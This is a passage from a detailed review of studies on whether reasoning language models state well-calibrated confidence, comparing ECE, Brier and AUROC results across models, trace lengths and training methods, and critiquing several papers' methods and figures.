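Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with their non-reasoning counterparts. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ with Qwen2.5, GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5, and Qwen3 in thinking mode with Qwen3 in non-thinking mode. Every model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual knowledge. The other four are the mathematics and non-mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two collections of hard multiple-choice questions.

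All the models received the same instructions to reason towards an answer, assess their confidence step by step and choose one of the ten verbal bands. Because the ordinary models also wrote a chain of thought, the experiment compares long, self-checking reasoning with short reasoning, not with an immediate answer.

The factual questions are the most useful test, because reasoning does little to help a model recall a fact:

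| Questions | Ordinary → reasoning model | Share correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| TriviaQA | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
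| NonambigQA | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| NonambigQA | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

Both measures improved in all six rows even though accuracy fell in four of them, so the better calibration did not come from getting more answers right.

The reasoning models used a wider range of confidence levels. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely, and when it stated confidence above 60%, that confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly. But it rarely stated confidence below 55%, even on NonambigQA, where half its answers were wrong.

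The evidence that R1-Distill-Qwen has better calibration than Qwen2.5 is stronger than the evidence that it has better discrimination. When Yoon and colleagues resampled the TriviaQA questions five times, the difference in AUROC (0.774 against 0.789) was smaller than its variation from sample to sample, about 0.02. When they sampled R1-Distill-Qwen's tokens at random, as its developers recommend, its AUROC fell slightly below Qwen2.5's on both sets of questions, but its ECE stayed much lower. GLM-Z1's gains in discrimination were much larger.

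### The count of 33 out of 36

Yoon and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) report that the reasoning model was strictly better on the calibration measures in 33 of 36 comparisons, which covered six models and six question sets.

One row in the preprint's tables is almost certainly a copy of another, which affects this count. QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode are different models, but all 24 of their values (accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC on six sets) match to the third decimal place. The three exceptions involve neither model, so dropping either row leaves 27 wins out of 30.

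In all three exceptions, AUROC was worse. If ECE also counts, there is a fourth, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE than Qwen2.5 on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094). The count is then 26 out of 30, still a large majority.

On the multiple-choice questions, however, the reasoning models also got more answers right, which by itself improves the Brier score. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen had a Brier score of 0.121 and an accuracy of 78.5%, against 0.170 and 66.9% for Qwen2.5. The higher accuracy lowers the Brier score's uncertainty term by about 0.05, which accounts for the whole improvement.

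Yoon and colleagues blame the exceptions on the multiple-choice format. When an ordinary model's result appeared among the options, it tended to state 95% confidence. When the result was missing, it tended to pick the closest option and state 85%. They call the resulting advantage in AUROC unearned. But if a model's result isn't among the options, the model has made a mistake, and users would want its confidence to reflect that. The objection is fair only in that open questions provide no such clue.

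### Confidence at different points in the trace

Yoon and colleagues think long reasoning helps because the model can adjust its confidence along the way. They asked R1-Distill-Qwen which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, then interrupted its reasoning at each point to collect an answer and a confidence. The answer was always Cleisthenes, which is correct. Confidence rose after the reasoning included the fact that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out.

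They tested whether such adjustments bring confidence closer to the truth by cutting traces off at every tenth of their length, from 0% to 100%, on the two factual sets, where accuracy changes little as the trace goes on. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily with longer traces. On TriviaQA, each further tenth of the trace lowered R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE by about 0.007 and raised its AUROC by about 0.008. The ordinary models mostly showed no reliable trend, and where there was one, calibration got worse. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best with no chain of thought.

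Part of the reasoning models' improvement comes from how poorly they score without a reasoning trace. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's Brier score improved from 0.365 with no trace to 0.241 with a full one. Qwen2.5, an ordinary model, scored 0.303 with chain of thought and did better without it. At least half of R1-Distill-Qwen's gain therefore only brought it level with Qwen2.5. Answering immediately is probably an unfamiliar task for a model trained to reason at length, so its score without a trace is a weak baseline.

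### Removing parts of the trace

Yoon and colleagues also tested which parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces matter by removing one component at a time and having the model answer again from the rest. In one version, they removed the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. In another, they removed hedging words such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, they removed alternatives, corrections and backtracking, keeping only the steps that supported the final answer.

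| What precedes the answer | TriviaQA: ECE | Brier | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.247 | 0.718 |
| No hedging words | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.784 |
| Supporting steps only | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.320 | 0.728 |
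| No trace | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.618 |

On TriviaQA, keeping only the supporting steps of the trace left ECE about as high as removing the whole trace. Similarly, writing one supporting reason did not improve the volunteers' calibration in 1980. Brier score and AUROC worsened about half as much when the trace was reduced to its supporting steps as when it was removed. On NonambigQA, keeping only the supporting steps lowered AUROC by 0.021, compared with 0.131 for removing the whole trace. The supporting steps seem to carry a good deal of information about which answers are right, but without the rest of the trace the model states too high a confidence.

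Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking matter most, both for calibration and for telling right answers from wrong ones. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker than they suggest. GPT-4.1 edited the reasoning traces, but it received only the part of each trace before the model assessed its confidence. The fairest baseline is therefore probably the trace without that assessment, not the full trace. Compared with that baseline, keeping only the supporting steps lowered AUROC by 0.029 on TriviaQA and raised it by 0.010 on NonambigQA.

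The edit removed hedges as well as alternatives. In one example, the model had to name the country whose highest order is the Order of the Elephant. In the original trace, it leaned towards Denmark, considered Sweden and Norway, and said it was not completely certain. The edited version said only that the order is associated with Denmark and gave Denmark as the answer. Removing hedges alone produced about half of the rise in ECE on both question sets, measured from the same baseline, so the missing alternatives may be responsible for only the other half.

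### Why removing hedges improved discrimination

Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen was more overconfident without hedging words, but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA without these words, it stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time, and its answers were generally right at 95% and generally wrong at 65%.

The reported scores make it possible to work out roughly what happened. Suppose the model gave 95% to 62% of its answers and got 94% of those right, and gave 65% to the other 38% and got only 38% of those right. Then

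$$\text{ECE} = 0.62 \times |0.94 - 0.95| + 0.38 \times |0.38 - 0.65| \approx 0.11.$$

The same figures give a Brier score of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.83, very close to the reported 0.154 and 0.837. Nearly all the calibration error comes from the answers given 65% confidence, of which only about 38% were correct. Someone who knew this could replace the 65% with 38%, and the confidence scores would still separate right answers from wrong ones equally well.

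Yoon and colleagues suggest that using only two confidence levels gives a model an advantage in AUROC. But ties count as half, so merging several levels into two raises AUROC only if the order of the finer levels was misleading. The model's confidence may also have separated right answers from wrong ones better with the edited traces, perhaps partly because of how GPT-4.1 edited them. It had to turn phrases such as "I think it's Danish" into plain statements or delete them, and it may have been able to identify the true ones. The researchers checked 100 of these edits by hand and judged that nine either still contained hedges or changed the content.

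### Ordinary models that imitate long reasoning

If long reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate, ordinary models should benefit from it too. Yoon and colleagues tested this by giving three ordinary models three reasoning traces from R1-Distill-Qwen as examples to follow. All three models improved on every measure on both factual question sets. GLM-4 improved the most, with its expected calibration error falling from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA.

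This experiment doesn't fully isolate slow thinking as the source of the gains, although the published abstract says it does. The ordinary models' baseline came from a two-turn version of the prompt, which generally produced worse confidence estimates than the one-turn version. When Qwen2.5 imitated the traces, its AUROC on NonambigQA was 0.696, lower than its 0.720 with the one-turn prompt. Examples may also teach a model to use more of the confidence scale, even if it doesn't learn to question its answer. A comparison with three ordinary examples would have helped separate these effects.

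Yoon and colleagues found that making reasoning traces longer did not consistently improve calibration. They added the word "Wait," to the end of finished traces, which prompts the model to keep reasoning, and repeated this for several rounds. They concluded that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the quantity. They also found that the reasoning models' advantage in calibration grew with model size.

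### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Developers can produce a reasoning model by *distillation*, training it on traces from a stronger model. They can also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Zeng and colleagues compared how both methods affect stated confidence. Skywork-32B allows an especially direct test because its developers applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the distilled models in the study.

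The questions included AIME, a mathematics competition, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and two factual sets called SimpleQA and FreshQA. The models stated their confidence as a percentage, and the table gives the ECE:

| Model | Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.702 | 0.483 |
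| Skywork-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.624 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 0.570 | 0.354 | 0.515 | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.299 |

On mathematics and science, distillation greatly reduced ECE, and reinforcement learning reduced it further. But much of the improvement from distillation came from higher accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B got 10% of the AIME answers right, and the distilled model got 66%. If both models were overconfident across the whole scale, their average confidence was about 85% and 90%, respectively. In that case, distillation didn't lower the model's confidence, but it brought accuracy closer to it. The distilled model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.695 to 0.813.

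Skywork-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, got fewer AIME answers right than the distilled model it started from (51%), yet its ECE was lower and its AUROC reached 0.928. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain the improvement. By the same estimate, its average confidence was about 70%. The AIME results are rough because each model answered only 60 different questions, five times each.

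On AIME, low confidence was a much better sign of error, relative to chance, in the distilled model than in Qwen2.5-32B. Zeng and colleagues worry that distillation makes errors harder to spot, and a measure of how well low confidence picks out wrong answers did fall from 0.959 to 0.753. But the chance level on this measure equals the share of answers that are wrong, which fell further, from 0.90 to 0.34.

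It is unclear why reinforcement learning should help. It usually rewards only right answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, as Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident. This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' results, in which Skywork-32B was better calibrated than the distilled model but still had a sizeable ECE on most question sets.

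*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* seems to contradict them more directly. It reports that reinforcement learning makes models extremely overconfident, while fine-tuning on examples leaves them much better calibrated. But it measures confidence by answer-token probability, and a model could become more certain by that measure and still state its confidence more accurately.

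### Answers in place of "I don't know"

On the factual questions, the distilled models were worse calibrated than their ordinary counterparts, and reinforcement learning only partly corrected this. The smaller reasoning models also almost never declined to answer. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered, compared with 76 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 63 for Skywork-32B. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, compared with 81 for DeepSeek-R1.

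Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that small reasoning models are less aware of the limits of their knowledge. The count alone is weak evidence, because the prompt asked for a "best guess" and a confidence score. A model that follows this instruction should always answer and express any doubt through its confidence score.

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered some questions that Qwen2.5-32B had declined. It got 3.7% of them right and had an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of about 75%. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the questions that only it had attempted, but its confidence was still far too high. It got 11.4% of them right with an average confidence of about 50%.

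The loss may come from how developers train open models, not from reasoning itself. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wei and others, in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and *more* often declined to answer.

### The same two models in both studies

Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on factual questions, and Zeng and colleagues found worse. Both tested Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. The way the models had to state their confidence explains part of it. In an additional test, Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability in place of a band:

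| Study | Questions | Form of confidence | ECE, ordinary → distilled | AUROC, ordinary → distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | TriviaQA | Ten bands | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Yoon and colleagues | TriviaQA | Number | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 |
| Yoon and colleagues | NonambigQA | Ten bands | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Yoon and colleagues | NonambigQA | Number | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
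| Zeng and colleagues | FreshQA | Number | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |
| Zeng and colleagues | SimpleQA | Number | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |

When models state their confidence as bare numbers, most of the calibration advantage disappears. Results were mixed for the other pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested. GLM-Z1 had a much higher ECE than GLM-4 on NonambigQA (0.306 against 0.217), while Qwen3 had the same ECE with its thinking mode on or off, and EXAONE-Deep did slightly better than its counterpart. Discrimination, by contrast, improved in all four pairs on both question sets. Long reasoning seems to help models distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones, but whether this improves calibration depends on the confidence scale.

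The results also depend on which questions each study scored. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only from questions that a model attempted, which excluded the many that Qwen2.5-32B declined. On questions that both kinds of model attempted, the gap in ECE narrowed to 0.591 against 0.640. SimpleQA is also so hard that both models got at most 7% right. Any model that consistently states 70% or 80% confidence will have a very high ECE there, with or without reasoning.

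### Newer models

The problem persists in more recent reasoning models. Xi and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets and had Qwen3-14B answer each question ten times, stating its confidence as a number from 1 to 100. They also trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates the chance of a right answer from the model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning trace.

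| Questions | Share correct | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough average confidence of 91% on TriviaQA and 73% on SimpleQA. The model's confidence falls by only about 18 points on the harder questions, while its accuracy falls by 66. The smaller Ministral-3-8B was even more overconfident on the first three sets.

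In one trace, Qwen3-14B had to name the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, which was Glasgow. It wrote that it was not 100% sure about York, then stated 85% confidence.

The probe has an advantage in calibration because Xi and colleagues fitted it to 10,000 TriviaQA questions with known answers. But it also separated right from wrong answers better than the model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions. The model's activations therefore contain information about its chance of being right that its stated confidence leaves out. Most of this information is about which questions the model can answer. Among repeated answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650.

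All the models that Yoon, Zeng and Xi and their colleagues tested have publicly available weights, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. Developers publish calibration figures for some stronger models, but the scoring rules can distort them. *First-step Evaluation Report* scores several models on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions on which researchers compare stated confidence with accuracy. It prints a grading prompt that records a confidence of 100 if a response contains no confidence score. Missing scores aren't rare, since Qwen3-14B gave no usable number in 28% of its NQ-open traces. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers right, states 70% confidence four times out of five and otherwise states none. Its ECE should be 0.60, but this rule would make it 0.66.

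### Cautious wording

Even if a model states no number, readers can pick up its confidence from its tone. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the tone of a reasoning trace matches the model's internal confidence. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how firm each step sounded on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways, using activations, token probabilities and repeated continuations of the same trace. For a step with firmness $D$ and internal confidence $C$, they defined faithfulness as

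$$F = 1 - |D - C|.$$

To isolate the effect of training, they compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1. The table uses the estimate of internal confidence that draws on activations, and a summary score based on $F$:

| Model | Questions | Firmness of wording | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.819 → 0.694 |
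| Llama-3.1-8B | SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.821 → 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.914 → 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.884 → 0.642 |

After reasoning training, the models' traces contained much more hesitation and self-correction, but their internal confidence hardly changed. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution faithful to their internal confidence.

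Cautious wording can match a model's accuracy better even when it doesn't reflect the model's internal confidence. In Zeng and colleagues' sample of SuperGPQA questions, Qwen2.5-14B, which is twice the size of the 7B model, got only 29% right. If the 7B model did no better, a firmness of 0.58 fits its accuracy better than 0.96 did. Gani and colleagues did not report accuracy for these models, so their comparison can't show whether the new wording matched accuracy better. The three estimates of internal confidence also disagreed. Across traces, the firmness of the wording had a rank correlation of 0.631 with the estimate from token probabilities, but only 0.104 with the estimate from repeated continuations.

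In the larger group of questions where accuracy is available, the tone of the reasoning was a poor guide to accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 6% of its answers right on Humanity's Last Exam and 76% on a set of legal questions. Yet its reasoning traces sounded slightly firmer on the exam, with an average firmness of 0.680 compared with 0.666 on the legal questions.

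## Does longer reasoning improve confidence or inflate it?

People often mix up three comparisons when they discuss "longer reasoning." Researchers can compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one, as Yoon, Zeng and their colleagues did. They can give the same model a larger reasoning budget and measure how its confidence changes. Or they can keep the budget fixed and check whether answers with long traces are wrong more often than answers with short ones. These comparisons can give opposite results. If a model writes most on the hardest questions, its longest traces will often end in wrong answers, even if the extra reasoning helps.

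### The same model with a larger budget

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA, SimpleQA, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and StrategyQA (questions that require unstated intermediate steps). The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 and often gave more than 85 when they were wrong.

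The test of reasoning depth covers only Claude and o3-mini, at low, medium and high settings, because the researchers couldn't control the other models' reasoning budgets well enough. Averaged over both models, more reasoning improved accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, moving from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. Results on StrategyQA changed little. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. The abstract's statement that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning therefore fits the SimpleQA results but not the average.

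Accuracy may explain the difference between the question sets. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence on GPQA rose by about 5 points while accuracy rose by about 11. Confidence may well have risen on both GPQA and SimpleQA, with calibration improving only where accuracy rose more than confidence did.

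### Questions the models never got right

Mei and colleagues also measured ECE on just the questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning budget. Between the low and high settings, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero in every bin, so ECE equals average confidence. The increase therefore shows that the models became more confident in these wrong answers, but it doesn't show that their overall calibration got worse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions that it can't distinguish by difficulty. With a small budget, it solves 50 and states 50% confidence on all 100. With a large budget, it solves those 50 and ten more, and states 60% on all 100. It is perfectly calibrated both times, yet its ECE on the 40 questions it never solves rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

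Judging whether the extra reasoning did harm also requires knowing how much confidence rose on the right answers. If that rise was more than 7 points, o3-mini's confidence may have become a better guide to which of its answers were right.

Mei and colleagues compare the result with earlier research in which people given more time to think became more confident even when their answers stayed the same.

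### Newer models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) compared GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort. Most of the benefit seems to come from a moderate amount of reasoning, though part of it may reflect higher accuracy rather than better-calibrated confidence. A quarter of the questions were designed to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and reasoning is little help on those.

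Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, had them solve it step by step, then showed them their answer and asked how likely it was to be right. The study compares confidence before and after reasoning, so it doesn't test the effect of reasoning length. But both ratings apply to the same answers, so a change in accuracy can't explain any difference between them.

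| Model | Questions | ECE, before → after solving | AUROC, before → after solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
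| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

Before Claude solved the mathematics problems, its confidence was no better than chance at predicting which ones it would get right, but afterwards it was a good predictor. Solving the logic puzzles made Claude's confidence a worse predictor and less well calibrated, while GPT-5.4's calibration improved a great deal. If both models were overconfident throughout, solving the puzzles lowered GPT-5.4's average confidence by about 20 points and raised Claude's by about 13, so the same kind of working can evidently make one model less confident and another more so.

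### Guessing how sure the experts were

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report that confidence rose with the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Here, confidence means the model's estimate of how sure climate scientists were of a finding, not how sure the model was of its own answers. Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many findings in their reports as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels from 300 sentences in these reports and asked the model to guess them.

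They then scored the labels from 0 to 3 and called the model overconfident if its average guess was higher than the scientists' average label. But a model could guess "very high" and still have low confidence in that label. The experiment therefore measures how strong the model rates the science to be, not whether its confidence is lower when its guesses are wrong.

The model's guesses were 6% too high with no thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. The researchers found a similar rise, from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens, when the model guessed how strongly the International Agency for Research on Cancer believes that various substances and exposures cause cancer. Both increases occurred within the first 2% of the range tested, which went up to 24,576 tokens.

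Accuracy on the climate sentences was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small thinking budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The peak amounts to ten more correct answers out of 300 than without thinking.

Web search had a much larger effect. It raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the model may have found the labels through its searches. The sentences come from public reports that print the label in brackets after each sentence, and the paper describes no attempt to keep those reports out of the search results. The researchers had also put the labelled sentences online. Without a test that blocks these pages, we can't conclude from the 89.3% that the model judged the evidence well.

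### "Calibration drift"

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism by which long reasoning could inflate confidence. In their account, the first few tokens of a trace commit the language model to a hypothesis, which also settles whether the answer is right. The model conditions the rest of the trace on that hypothesis, so supporting text accumulates and confidence rises without the answer becoming more accurate. They predict that as reasoning gets longer, expected calibration error (ECE) will fall at first, because brief reasoning fixes simple slips, and then rise.

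They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B with 47 trick questions. One concerns a frog that climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slides back 2 metres each night. It gets out on day 8, but the tempting answer is 10. Four prompts asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the table, average confidence is the sum of the reported accuracy and overconfidence:

| Reasoning requested | Share correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
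|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns can't both be right. Gaps in different bins can cancel out in the overall average but not in ECE, so

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)\Bigr| = |\text{overconfidence}|.$$

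An ECE of 0.044 is impossible when average confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.493, and the other three rows have the same problem. The claim that calibration got worse and then better depends on the ECE column. If the other columns are correct, the model was almost certain of its answers from the start, and with the most reasoning its accuracy rose by 28 points and its overconfidence halved. The rise in accuracy counts against the idea that the first few tokens settle the answer, and Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models can change course.

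The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary. Only 574 of the 1,368 replies (42%) contained a usable answer and confidence. A model that is unsure may be more likely to hedge in words than give a number, so dropping those replies could make it look more confident than it was. The share of usable replies may also have differed between prompts. The researchers tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning, so they have no evidence on whether its calibration changes with the reasoning budget.

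### Long traces as a warning sign

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, treated a short trace as a sign of confidence, without changing the budget. They tested six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 on ten datasets. Trace length separated right from wrong answers about as well as stated confidence did, with average AUROCs within two or three points. For OpenThinker2-32B, for example, the AUROC of trace length ranged from 0.616 on SuperGPQA to 0.810 on TriviaQA. The two signals also contained different information, since adding them on a common scale beat either one alone in 110 of 120 tests of the larger models.

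Newer models also tend to reason longer when they answer wrongly. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. On four sets of questions, the median reasoning trace for a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for a right one.

Difficulty may only partly explain why longer reasoning traces are more often wrong. Hard questions take longer and more often go wrong, so Devic and colleagues compared traces on 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Correct traces were longer on harder problems, but trace length still predicted errors better than chance among problems with the same rating. These ratings may not fully account for difficulty, since a problem that GPT-4o rates as easy could be hard for another model.

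GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so it penalizes long wrong answers less. Devic and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out the division. Average AUROC for trace length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the division isn't needed for the increase. Both gains are small, however, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.559 with GRPO and to 0.569 with the variant.

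Devic and colleagues put more weight on what they call forking tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model could easily have continued differently. Longer traces contain more of them, and counting them predicts errors about as well as measuring length. Althoubi thinks such counts predict errors only because they track length. In Qwen3-8B, the number of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.807 on 500 mathematics problems, but this fell to 0.474, slightly below chance, once Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict.

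Althoubi also disputes Devic and colleagues' claim that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. On the same mathematics problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in four reasoning models and 0.878 in four non-reasoning ones. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the type of question. Response length varies widely on open-ended mathematics problems but much less on the knowledge and multiple-choice questions that Devic and colleagues mostly used.

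Trace length is hard to use as a general warning, though. In all eight models Althoubi tested, the AUROC for trace length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on other question sets than on those mathematics problems. Devic and colleagues found that both length and stated confidence became less informative on the hardest problems, where warnings would be most useful.

### Why long traces can signal errors and still help

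The chance that an answer is right *given that* its trace was long differs from the chance that it would be right if someone *made* the trace longer. Similarly, patients who spend longest in hospital are often the sickest, but sending them home early wouldn't make them healthier.

Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on each of 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then writes 5,000 tokens on each of 100 hard questions and gets 40 right. A long trace is then a clear sign that the answer is more likely to be wrong. But with only 500 tokens for each hard question, the model might have got only 25 of them right. In that case, Devic and colleagues' finding and the average improvement that Mei and colleagues found with larger budgets would both hold for the same model.

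If a model has to write another 5,000 tokens after settling on an answer, it could use them to check the answer, such as by doing a calculation a second way, or it could repeat its case in other words. Suppose the model is 60% sure, which means odds of 3 to 2. If it restates a supporting point three times and treats each restatement as new evidence that doubles the odds, they rise to 12 to 1, or 92%, though the chance that the answer is right is still 60%. Such repetition would be more likely on factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the fact has little to check. This could explain why more reasoning helped on GPQA but worsened calibration on SimpleQA.

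Some evidence fits this account. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that as Qwen2.5 worked through primary-school mathematics problems, its uncertainty fell by similar amounts whether its final answer was right or wrong. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence level, then later had them decide whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four non-reasoning models, confidence stated on a ten-level verbal scale predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. The same pattern held in four reasoning models. If stated confidence partly measures how ready a model is to stand by its answer, text that makes the model more committed to the answer should raise its confidence, whether or not the answer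 is right. But Kumaran didn't vary the length of the reasoning.

However, longer reasoning doesn't always make a model stick to its answer. Althoubi cites a 2025 study in which Ghosal and others made models continue past their natural stopping point. The models' answers became less accurate and varied more from run to run, so confidence measured by agreement between runs would have fallen. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to finished reasoning traces to extend them, calibration didn't consistently improve.

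### Adding length at random

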